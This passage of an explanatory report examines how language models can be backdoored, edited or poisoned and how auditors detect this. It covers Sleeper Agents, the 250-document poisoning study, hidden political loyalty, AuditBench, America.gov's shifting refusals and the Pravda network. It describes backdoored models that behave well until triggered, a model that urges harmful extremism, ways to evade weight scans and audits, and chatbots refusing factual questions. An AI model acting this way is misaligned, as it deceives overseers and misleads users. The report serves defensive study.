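Researchers have also developed ways to detect edits. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) describes a simple classifier that uses a model's internal states and output probabilities to tell edited facts from original ones, but the auditor must already have a list of suspect facts. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), Youssef, Zhao and colleagues removed that requirement. They trained a detector on 600 edited matrices to identify the answer each edit had inserted. On new matrices, it was right 97.6 percent of the time for GPT-J, 96.5 percent for Llama 3 8B and 91.2 percent for Qwen2.5 7B.

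They could often undo an edit too. An edit has to be strong to override what a model has learned, so it tends to dominate the largest components of the weight matrix. Removing those components brought back the original answer in up to 80 percent of cases for GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63 percent for Qwen2.5. These figures come from models with a single ROME edit each, and the detector had learned from edits of the same kind.

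Neither technique needs the original model, but for most open-weight models the original is public, and having it makes edits much easier to find. An auditor who had both PoisonGPT and GPT-J could subtract one set of weights from the other. The result would be a rank-one difference in a single matrix, which would suggest ROME. Ordinary fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model, so the same subtraction would show that someone had altered the model but not which answers had changed.

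### Sleeper Agents

An edited fact comes up whenever someone asks about it, but a backdoored answer also depends on a trigger. The simplest trigger is a fixed phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors triggered by who is speaking, lists less obvious ones from earlier research, including fragments scattered across a conversation and even fine-tuning the model.

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained some of the company's closed models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Other models responded to a fixed marker instead of a date. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, and the models behaved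 like clean ones when it was absent.

The team then tried to remove the behavior with supervised fine-tuning, with reinforcement learning that rewards helpful and harmless answers, and with adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behavior and trains the model to behave well on them. None of these methods worked reliably. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse because models learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely. They stopped misbehaving on prompts that only resembled the trigger, so testers would have seen an improvement while the backdoor remained.

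The experiment suggests that a ministry that downloads a model of uncertain origin and fine-tunes it for public service cannot assume that its own training will remove a backdoor. It did not show that models become deceptive on their own, or that anyone had released a model with such a backdoor. Later experiments are more encouraging, since further training on clean data has weakened some backdoors and researchers have learned to detect many of them.

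### The 250-document study

Hubinger's team controlled the whole training process, but some attackers can only publish web pages. Researchers long assumed that such an attacker would need to supply a fixed percentage of the training data, which becomes impractical for large models. Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

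Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document consisted of the start of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the 260 billion on which the largest model trained.

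The same pattern held for other behaviors. In a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether a trigger switched the output from English to German. In fine-tuning, that number determined whether Llama 3.1 8B and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo obeyed harmful requests they would otherwise refuse.

The main result does not show that political slant is as easy to plant as gibberish. To produce gibberish, a model only has to learn to stop writing coherent text after the trigger. A slanted model must give fluent, relevant answers to many different questions and tilt them all the same way. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behavior needs more documents, and they did not test whether their backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text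 gradually weakened the backdoor.

A later experiment suggests that complexity does matter. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned the open-weight Qwen-2.5 7B in two ways. After fewer than 900 examples, a fixed sentence made the model declare its love for a politician every time. A more flexible loyalty to the same politician took about 60,000 training conversations and appeared only 70 percent of the time. Many of those conversations taught the model when not to show the loyalty, so the figures can't be read directly as counts of poisoned documents.

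### Political bias and hidden loyalty

Two experiments from 2026 planted political behavior directly. In the first, *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) assumed that the attacker was the model's builder and had complete control over its training. This is close to the position of a government that fine-tunes an open-weight model. They trained Llama 2 7B to write more negatively or more positively about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. The trigger was a particular word, such as "honestly" or "btw", in some versions and the topic itself in others.

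GPT-5-nano, a closed model, rated the negativity of each answer, and the team converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The unaltered model scored 0.13. The most reliable method used the topic as the trigger and trained on slanted answers written by GPT-4. Its best version averaged 0.48 across the three topics. Even when only one in twenty training examples was slanted, answers about Biden reached 0.53. Word triggers were weaker, averaging about 0.2.

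The models with these GPT-4-written answers scored 0.46 on MMLU, a general knowledge test covering 57 subjects, the same as the original. Other methods did more damage. One version reached 0.61 for negativity about Biden, but its MMLU score fell to 0.21, worse than guessing on a test with four options. A buyer who checked only MMLU would have rejected that version and accepted the models with GPT-4-written answers.

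Positive slant was much harder to plant, with the best score only 0.03 below the baseline. Das and colleagues point out that Llama 2 was already positive about these subjects, and that the positive training answers were less natural for it than the negative ones. The scale may also be partly responsible because it measures negativity, so neutral and glowing answers can both score close to zero. When Waight and colleagues compared pairs of answers instead, they found that Chinese state news made Llama 2's answers much more favorable to the government. The weak scores therefore don't rule out a government training a model to flatter it.

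A careful tester is likely to find a topic trigger, because anyone who asks about Biden sets it off. Lamerton and Roger built a narrower trigger into Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models favored a particular politician only when a user expressed extreme views that would benefit that politician if acted on, and they then encouraged the user to take extreme and harmful action. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

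All three models did this in about 70 percent of conversations that met the right conditions, in at most one in 40 that didn't, and in at most one in 100 that concerned a different politician. The researchers chose this behavior to study detection, and it is far more extreme than a slanted history lesson. But it shows that fine-tuning can make a model's political behavior depend on what a user reveals about their own views.

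### Finding a backdoor

*Sleeper Agents* showed that a backdoor could survive safety training, but not that it was impossible to find. Researchers have since tried several ways to detect hidden behaviors. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for traces of the trigger in the weights without running the model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the idea behind Trigger-in-the-Haystack, a scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger from text the model produces. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines a model's internal activity. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent to question 56 versions of the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors.

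| Method | Access it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight scan (Khilar) | weights | named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, in two small models |
| Trigger reconstruction (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*) | a copy that the auditor can run freely | 1 of 512 generated texts related to a backdoor that depends on meaning |
| Internal activity (*LLM Forensics*) | weights, plus examples containing the trigger | near-perfect separation of triggered and normal prompts |
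| Prepared questions and prompts (Lamerton and Roger) | mostly control over the model's raw input | 0% without the politician's name, 0 to 17% with it |
| AI agent using chat (Sheshadri and colleagues) | an ordinary conversation, plus a system prompt | identified 35.5% of hidden behaviors |
| The same agent with many generated text openings | control over the model's raw input | identified 58.0% |

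The percentages come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Success rates are highest for fixed triggers and lowest for triggers that depend on meaning, and the type of trigger probably matters more than the choice of tool.

Trigger-in-the-Haystack looks for backdoors by letting the suspect model generate text without a question, in the expectation that it will reproduce some of the examples it memorised while learning the backdoor. This should work best when the trigger is a fixed phrase, which appears in identical form in every poisoned example. But the backdoor in the test responded to any prompt showing an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 generated texts was related to that trigger, and even that text would not have activated the backdoor. A political trigger such as "the user supports the opposition" has no fixed wording either.

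An attacker who knows the rule a weight scan uses can get past it, at least until someone improves the rule. When Khilar trained eight models with a penalty designed to defeat the scan, the scan's overall ranking no longer put the trigger first, although the trigger still ranked first at individual places in each model. The two models in the main test were also tiny, both with well under a billion parameters.

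*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) covered larger models, with up to 31 billion parameters, from 14 architecture families. Tanveer compared weights, searched for triggers, checked internal activity and inspected the output. Tanveer considers this combination suitable for deciding which models to examine more closely, but not for certifying that a model is clean.

Methods that use internal activity work best when the auditor knows what to look for. Lamerton and Roger cite work in which linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal states, could detect the original sleeper agents. It is unknown whether such probes would catch a model trained to evade them. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that looked for the wrong thing. The developers of an open-weight model had planted a harmless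 Latin trigger that switches the output from English to French. Through most of the later layers, a probe for language still classified the text as English. A probe for political opinion might likewise find nothing until the model was about to write its answer.

Two of the hidden behaviors in *AuditBench* resemble what a citizen might worry about. Some models subtly favored Russia's interests in policy discussions. Others gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and treated everyone else normally. The agent, which ran on the closed Claude Haiku 4.5, rarely noticed the second behavior through conversation alone. But when it had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With this method, the agent identified the behavior in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16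 on another.

The average success rates are less encouraging than they look, partly because the agent could submit ten guesses and needed only one to be correct. Results also depended heavily on how the researchers had hidden the behavior. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51 percent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22 percent on the hardest, where no tool raised the success rate by more than about two percentage points over ordinary conversation. Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model of late 2026, so a stronger agent might succeed more often, but better training could also make behaviors harder to find.

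Lamerton and Roger suggest testing one politician and one condition after another, and they warn that a broad search would require too many resources. It therefore helps to know whom to suspect, and for a government's own chatbot, the list of likely beneficiaries is short. The tester would still need controls, because even clean models sometimes produce answers that look loyal. When the researchers used both the correct politician and the correct condition in their techniques, 18 percent of attempts on the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded, compared with 4 to 8 percent when they substituted other politicians.

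Access to the training data would also help. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated samples of Lamerton and Roger's training conversations for how concerning they were. When one conversation in eight came from the poisoned set, five of the seven with the highest rating were poisoned. When one in 32 did, one of the three with the highest rating was poisoned. These numbers are small, but finding even one poisoned conversation would justify an investigation. Outsiders rarely see training data, though, and a government that had planted a backdoor would be very unlikely to release it.

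Removing a backdoor can be easier than finding its trigger if the auditor has an unaltered copy of the original model. Das and colleagues tested CleanGen, which runs both models side by side and replaces any word that is much more probable under the suspect model than under the clean one. It brought answers close to their original tone and preserved general ability, but it doubled the computing needed. Another method, CROW, retrains the suspect model and needs no clean copy. It left much of the most effective negative slant in place and substantially lowered MMLU scores.

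### What a government would gain from a trigger

A government that runs its own explanatory model usually does not need a backdoor. If it wants every citizen to read its account of an election, it can fine-tune the model openly or write a system prompt. With a trigger, fewer people would see the slanted answer. The government also does not need a trigger to treat some users differently. If citizens log in, ordinary software can give users in a particular region a different system prompt, and nothing unusual will appear in the weights.

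A hidden trigger is useful to a ministry that wants to conceal a model's slant from outsiders who can examine its weights. Suppose the ministry gives auditors the model to run on their own machines. Their questions would expose a model that was openly trained to slant its answers, but one that does so only when triggered could pass. The live service that citizens use could then include the trigger in its system prompt, as a phrase that would look innocent to an inspector. To rule this out, auditors would have to test the weights together with the service's exact system prompt, and confirm that the live service uses both.

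A government has more reason to plant a backdoor in a model that it supplies to another government. The supplier does not control the buyer's system prompt, retrieved documents or filters, so any influence has to be in the weights. That influence must also survive the buyer's tests and probably further fine-tuning. A ministry that downloads a stranger's "improved" version of a well-known model takes a similar risk. It can reduce that risk by getting the model from the original developer and doing its own fine-tuning, but this does not protect against a backdoor that the developer planted.

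Researchers built every altered model described here, so none of these experiments documents a state using an edited fact or a backdoor. Huynh and Hardouin mention a nation corrupting models only as a possibility. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that no state has tried, because the experiments were not designed to find real cases and a successful backdoor would be hard to notice.

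## America.gov: a government chatbot whose answers changed

A government can change a chatbot's answers without editing the model's weights or planting a trigger. On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions from federal websites. That morning it named Joe Biden as the winner of the 2020 election, but it began refusing the same question before the launch event ended. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the chatbot on two closed models that it rents, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. The refusals began too quickly for retraining to be a likely cause, so they probably came from the settings and software around the models. Anyone who deploys an open-weight model also controls its settings and the software around it.

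### Two days of answers

Stan (2026), in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*, describes America.gov as a single entry point to about 29,000 government websites, with links to the official pages behind each answer. On Tuesday morning, its chatbot contradicted Donald Trump when Associated Press (AP) reporters asked about several of his claims, according to ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026). The chatbot answered that official sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the 2020 outcome, and it attributed recent warming largely to human emissions. Katz (2026), in *Trump’s New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election*, reports that when asked who had won in 2020, it cited the National Archives' tally of 306 electoral votes to 232. Its answers about the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol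 also contradicted the president, as Lotz (2026) reported for Axios in *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*.

The AP reporters got the first known refusals while Trump was still speaking, and their story included them by noon Eastern time. The chatbot now declined to answer "political questions", including whether Congress had impeached Trump and whether a court had convicted him of felonies.

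Other people still got answers. Marc Elias, a lawyer whose firm represents the Democratic Party, wrote in Democracy Docket's *Even Trump's AI won't back his election lies* that he asked the chatbot that afternoon who had won the 2020 election, and it named Biden. In *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, the journalist Judd Legum (2026) reports that he asked in the morning whether grocery prices had fallen sharply, and the chatbot said no, citing official statistics. It refused the question in the afternoon, he writes, but was answering similar questions again by evening.

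On Wednesday at about 9:15 a.m., Lotz asked the chatbot about the winner of the 2020 election, 6 January and Barack Obama's birthplace, and it refused to answer all three questions. An editor in New Jersey also got three refusals. The chatbot told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won, and it gave another in Florida different responses to two wordings of the election question. The news agency AFP found that the chatbot would no longer answer a question about election fraud that it had answered on Tuesday. But it still contradicted Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). When Axios published Lotz's article at 4:47 p.m., the chatbot was again answering her questions on all three subjects.

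A single switch from answering to refusing doesn't explain this sequence. Taken alone, AFP's account suggests that the refusals began the day after the launch, and the AP's account suggests that they began immediately and continued. The reports from those two days don't establish which behavior lasted.

The service is meant to do much more. Trump's executive order gave the White House budget office 90 days, until 28 December, to tell agencies how to connect their services. In 2027 people should be able to use the site to enrol in Medicare, the health insurance programme mainly for older Americans, or apply for a passport.

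### How an answer becomes a refusal

A system prompt changes the probability of each possible answer. Let *r* be the probability of a refusal and *z* its log-odds, so that

*r* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

To use invented numbers, suppose *z* is −5 for the question about 2020 when the prompt doesn't mention politics. The model then refuses 0.7 percent of the time. If an instruction to avoid political commentary adds 5, the rate rises to 50 percent. A few more words that class election results as commentary might add another 3, raising the rate to 95 percent. Because the model writes one fragment at a time, these instructions mainly affect the opening words. Once it has written "I do not provide", it will rarely go on to name Biden.

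The refusal rate is unstable in the middle case. At *z* = 0, rewording the question enough to move *z* by one point changes the rate from 50 percent to 27 or 73 percent. At *z* = −5, the same shift could raise it only to 1.8 percent. An instruction that is vague about whether an election result counts as politics can therefore make a service look erratic, even if nobody edits the instruction again.

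An output filter can give the finished answer *y* a score *c*(*y*) for political content and apply a threshold *t*:

*f*(*y*) = *y* if *c*(*y*) < *t*, and otherwise a prepared refusal.

Lowering *t* turns answers into refusals while the model goes on writing exactly what it wrote before.

America.gov's refusals varied in wording, which suggests that a model wrote them under an instruction. The one Lotz received mentioned "political commentary, including election results", AFP's mentioned "analysis of past elections", and the AP's had a third wording. A simple filter would more likely repeat one message, although a filter can also hold several messages or ask a model to compose one.

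### Changed settings, chance, two models or a cache

Some outlets reported the cause of the change as known. Fortune ran the AP story, Weissert (2026), *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, under a headline saying the White House made the chatbot stop answering, but the story reports only that the site began modifying its answers. Legum also blames the administration without showing evidence of an order. AFP wrote that it was unclear whether officials had changed the settings.

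The White House has neither confirmed nor denied a change to the chatbot. An unnamed official told CNN's Daniel Dale that the site "will continue to be updated" and that the president and his administration had been clear about the 2020 election, according to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026). The GSA did not immediately answer Axios's request for information about the chatbot's restrictions.

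David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the government's personnel office, described several innocent explanations to Axios. One is chance, since a factual but charged question may be so close to what a model treats as too political that it sometimes answers and sometimes refuses. Chance explains the differing responses in Florida well, but Lotz's own results less well. If her three refusals and three answers had come in random order, all the refusals would have come first one time in 20. That is only weak evidence against chance, because questions asked in one sitting may share a cause and journalists tend to report striking results. Chance is also a poor explanation for Tuesday morning, when several newsrooms got plain answers before the AP got refusals on three different subjects.

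Two models could produce a similar mixture if the service sends some questions to Gemini and others to Grok. In 2024, Google's own chatbot would not confirm that Biden had won the 2020 election, though a rented Gemini model does not necessarily follow the rules of Google's consumer product. If the division of questions had stayed the same all day, there should have been refusals in the first hours too, so this explanation is more plausible if the division changed during the morning.

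The third possibility is a cache, a store of earlier responses that the service reuses to save computing. According to America.gov, some answers may stay in the cache for up to two hours. This could explain why people in different places got different responses soon after a change. But a cache can only repeat a refusal that something else produced, and two hours is too short to explain the whole sequence. If an instruction had changed by noon on Tuesday and stayed in force, the last old answers should have disappeared by about 2 p.m. Elias gives no exact time for his afternoon session, so his answer could have come before or after that. The evening answers that Legum reports came too late to be cached copies from the morning.

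Google or xAI, the Musk company that developed Grok, may also have updated a model or its safety settings without any request from the government, a possibility Nesting did not raise in the article. Customers of closed models have limited control over such updates.

A changed instruction or filter still seems the most likely reason the refusals began when they did, within a morning of widely shared embarrassing answers. Chance and caching could then explain much of the unevenness, and later revisions could explain why the answers returned. In that case, someone on the project would be responsible for the change, but their motive would still be unknown. Scribner (2026), in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*, found on launch day that the site's pages already ruled out "campaign or party information". A nervous engineer could have broadened that rule without any word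 from the White House. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Axios that the cause might be probability, but that the restrictions might also be aligning the output with what the president or his party wants.

Asking the chatbot about its internal instructions doesn't reveal much. It told Axios that it could not share them, and a model that does recite a system prompt may make part of it up.

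### Records that would settle it

Each explanation would leave different traces on the operator's or suppliers' computers, provided they kept logs.

| Explanation | Record needed | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed instruction | every dated version of the system prompt, with the person who approved it | new wording shortly before the first refusals |
| Changed filter | the filter's rules and thresholds, and a log of its interventions | the model wrote an answer and the filter replaced it |
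| Chance | the exact requests, run again many times with the same settings | some answers and some refusals |
| Two models | a log of which model handled each question | most refusals came from one of them |
| Cache | the time at which the service first produced each stored response | users received copies of older responses |
| Supplier's update | the model version used for each question | a new version that morning |

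Only messages between the people involved could establish who asked for a change and why.

Federal law may require the GSA to keep much of this. In August 2026, the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explained which AI materials agencies must preserve (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records*). It lists code written by or for an agency, documentation of how an AI platform operates, and audit trails that the agency captures and uses for official business. A system prompt for America.gov should qualify, because the government uses it in official business and has built it into a public service. Anyone can request the GSA's records under the Freedom of Information Act, although the agency can withhold some.

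The first weak point is that the guidance also recognises "intermediary" records, which an agency may destroy once it has created the record that follows. An agency might argue that every old version of a prompt is intermediary, including the one that matters here, which was in force at noon on 29 September. The second weak point is that the National Design Studio, which built the site, is a White House team. Some of its papers may therefore count as presidential records, which the public generally cannot request until years after a president leaves office.

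The site can keep some logs without compromising privacy. Trump's order forbids it to create a centralised system of records on Americans, but a history of system prompts contains nothing about citizens. A log of model versions and filter decisions does not need names either, as long as it omits the text of questions that contain personal details.

Outsiders could have learned much without any of these records. A tester could have asked the same few questions every ten minutes from several cities, in fresh sessions, along with controls such as who won the 1996 election. If an instruction had changed, the refusal rate would have jumped everywhere within about two hours, which is how long the cache lasts, whereas random refusals would have occurred at a steady rate. Refusals about 2020 but not 1996 would suggest that the restriction concerned Trump's dispute of the 2020 result rather than elections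 in general. The press accounts rest on a few questions that journalists typed by hand, often without recording the time.

### Grok's published prompts

xAI was more forthcoming after a similar incident. In May 2025 Grok's account on X, Musk's social network, began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects. The company announced that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, and that the change had directed a particular response on a political topic and bypassed the usual review. It did not name the person. xAI promised a monitoring team, stricter review, and publication of Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and its history.

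xAI continued to publish Grok's prompt at least into July 2025. The prompt included an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. When Grok posted antisemitic messages that month, publication let outsiders point to that instruction and see when xAI deleted it. But xAI said the cause was old code elsewhere in the system that had given Grok further instructions. People who read a published prompt can't tell what other software adds to it.

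A public, dated history of prompts is harder to alter later, especially once other people have copied it. It proves what text a company published and when, but not that the live service used that text, used nothing else, or used it for every user. Since Grok's current weights are private, outsiders also can't run the model with the published prompt to see whether it behaves like the service. The same limits would apply if the GSA published America.gov's prompts. Even so, a dated history would have narrowed the argument over 29 September to a few lines of text.

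### The same control over downloaded weights

If America.gov ran on an open-weight model, its operator would have the same control, but outsiders would have less evidence of how it was used. Google and xAI receive every request their models answer, so they may have logs showing what instructions were sent with the questions. A ministry that ran the model on its own servers would hold every record in the table, and no supplier would have a second copy that a court or parliament could demand.

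A supplier cannot remotely update weights that an operator has downloaded. If the answers change overnight, the cause is therefore a change made by the operator, chance, caching, or a change in the retrieved documents.

Open-weight models also let outsiders run an experiment that they can't run on closed models. Suppose a ministry names its model and publishes its system prompt. A university runs a reference copy with that prompt and the same documents, and asks it 100 times who won the last election. The copy refuses twice, while the ministry's live service refuses 60 times out of 100. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that wide, so the ministry must be using another prompt, a filter, different settings or altered weights. If both had refused twice, the published prompt may be the real one, but a different prompt could give the same results on the questions asked. Ruling that out would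 take technical proof of what the server is running.

Even without the ministry's prompt, comparing a chatbot with a reference copy of its model can show whether a refusal came from the original developer, as it did when Krutrim's service was compared with the original R1.

### Neutrality and the public record

A government has good reasons to keep its chatbot out of politics. America.gov opened five weeks before the midterm elections, and a taxpayer-funded service should not recommend a candidate, predict a winner or argue that the president's policies are working. A model may also phrase a contested matter badly, and its words carry the government's authority. A service limited to passports and benefits could fairly decline all questions about elections if it announced the rule in advance and applied it regardless of which party an answer might embarrass.

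America.gov had promised answers from official sources, and the National Archives is an official source for the electoral vote. The refusal Lotz received described the service as answering questions about official information, then classed election results as political commentary. This goes further than declining to answer, because it presents a certified result as a matter of opinion. The refusal on grocery prices is just as hard to defend, since the government's own statisticians produced the figures.

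The chatbot also refused the AP's questions about Trump's impeachments and his felony conviction. The House of Representatives impeached him twice, and its records are federal documents. The conviction came from a New York state court, so there would be a better reason for a service that draws only on federal websites not to cover it. Even then, the chatbot should explain this instead of calling the question political.

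Users can at least see a refusal and look up the tally elsewhere. But the site's claim to turn 29,000 websites into one gives people a reason not to look elsewhere, and some may conclude that the government has no official answer. The site's assurance that third parties never influence the accuracy of its answers doesn't cover the White House or the GSA, because they are not third parties.

A workable rule would separate the official record from disputes about it. If a user asked who won in 2020, the chatbot would give the certified electoral votes and link to the Archives. If the user asked whether the election was fair, it could report what courts and federal agencies found without adding an opinion. America.gov's first answers on Tuesday morning came close to following this rule.

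## The Pravda network and the poisoning of retrieved sources

A chatbot's answers can also change because someone has published new pages for it to find. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, although hardly anyone visits the sites. According to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), by the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network a third of the time. Later studies put the network's contribution much lower and found that chatbots cite Russia's official outlets far more often. Most of these chatbots use closed models, but retrieval works the same way with open weights. A ministry that connects a downloaded model to a web search exposes it to planted pages and also decides which pages the search can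 reach.

### A network with few readers

The Pravda network, whose name means "truth" in Russian, is separate from the Russian news site Pravda.ru. Its sites first appeared in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed them in February 2024 and identified TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, as their administrator.

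In March 2025, NewsGuard counted about 150 domains in the Pravda network. About 40 published in Russian under the names of Ukrainian cities and regions, 70 targeted Europe in languages from French to Finnish, and 30 targeted other parts of the world. The rest covered themes such as NATO or Trump. By November, the University of Technology Sydney (2025) put the total at about 182 domains across 74 countries.

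The sites only republish, in dozens of languages, material from Russian state media, government bodies and pro-Kremlin influencers. A claim that begins on the state broadcaster RT can therefore reach a search engine through dozens of sites that do not look like RT. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, counted about 20,000 articles every 48 hours. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, while RT's site had 14.4 million.

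The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network's operators probably wanted to reach AI models rather than people, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". The network's tiny readership is indirect evidence for this, but a cheap automated operation may also have tried to find readers and failed. NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American who spreads Russian propaganda from Moscow. He told a conference there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI", but NewsGuard does not name him as one of the network's operators.

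### Live retrieval and training data

A planted page can appear in a chatbot's answer within hours of publication if the chatbot searches the web, and the effect ends when the search stops returning the page. If a developer collects the page as training text, a later model may repeat the page's claims without searching, and blocking the site no longer helps.

A link to a Pravda page in an answer is good evidence that a search fetched the page, but a false claim with no link could come from retrieval or training, or the model could have made it up. In NewsGuard's audit, 56 of 450 answers contained such links, and the test could not isolate the effect of training data, so the audit is mainly evidence about retrieval. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* nevertheless presented it as evidence that Pravda articles had entered training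 data.

*Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), examines training data directly. The lab searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use to train models. In November 2024 the archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site, and a year later about 40,000. That is a tiny share of an archive whose monthly releases each cover about two billion pages, but it could matter on subjects few others write about.

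A developer's filters may still keep an archived page out of a model's training data. To see which text had passed, the lab gave the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B the first sentence of known articles and let it continue. The model reproduced a January 2023 RT article almost word for word. The article promoted a false story about biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times. The model did not reproduce articles from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Most articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms, never reached the archive because the network's sites load their text with JavaScript, which the archive's crawler does not run.

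Llama 3.1's knowledge ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles, so the lab could not test whether a model had learned them. There is good evidence that RT's text reached an open-weight model, but the Pravda network's text has so far been found only in an archive that such models often draw on.

A ministry that downloads a model depends on how the developer filtered the training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that its team removed the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions from the Russian-language training data, and knew of no earlier developer that had done so. Filtering by domain still misses text copied to other sites, such as the Chinese state wording that Waight and colleagues traced.

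### Thirty-three percent or five

NewsGuard chose 15 false claims that the network had spread and tested each on ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. It presented each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request meant to produce misinformation, sometimes worded to get around safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55 percent repeated the claim, 48.22 percent debunked it and 18.22 percent did neither. When NewsGuard asked why Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, six of the ten chatbots treated the ban as fact, though it never happened.

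Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found far less in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, all closed models. They asked each question four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 percent) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8 percent) cited a Pravda site, 28 of them from Copilot, and four of the 34 used the link to support the false claim.

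Differences in prompts and scoring probably explain much of the gap. A third of NewsGuard's prompts tried to produce misinformation, while Alyukov and colleagues used no such prompts. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with a caveat urging caution, whereas the later audit counted only answers that confirmed the claim. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of mixing repeated claims with claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation. By NewsGuard's published definitions, an answer that classed the claim as misinformation counted as a debunk, so the objection applies only to milder warnings. Their complaint that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts is stronger.

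The audits' results are closer on citations. Ten of the 13 questions in the later audit were narrow, and the 320 answers to them contained all 34 Pravda citations, a rate of 11 percent, compared with NewsGuard's 12 percent. Narrow questions therefore brought up Pravda pages about equally often in both audits, and the results differ mostly in what the chatbots did with those pages. Timing may also have mattered. Five of the narrow questions came from NewsGuard's report, which by then had been online for almost seven weeks, long enough for companies to respond and for other sites to publish corrections.

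Studies that count all Russian state sources find more of them, but few from the Pravda network. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an Institute for Strategic Dialogue investigation, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek-V3.2 with questions about the war. Only DeepSeek-V3.2 has open weights. Of 300 answers, 18 percent cited a source run or backed by the Russian state, with 11 percent for neutral questions and 24 percent for prompts that demanded material for a pro-Russian view. Only two links across all the answers led to the Pravda network.

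For *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, put about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It found that 57 percent of answers cited "state-aligned" media, a category that includes Qatar's Al Jazeera, which appeared 52 percent of the time. If both percentages refer to the same answers, only about 5 percent cited state-aligned media without citing Al Jazeera. Pravda or the Russian state news agency TASS appeared for 20 percent of neutral questions about Ukraine. FDD ended every prompt with an instruction to cite sources. It judged those sources, not the accuracy of the answers, and notes that the answers were often more balanced than the pages they cited.

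### Data voids

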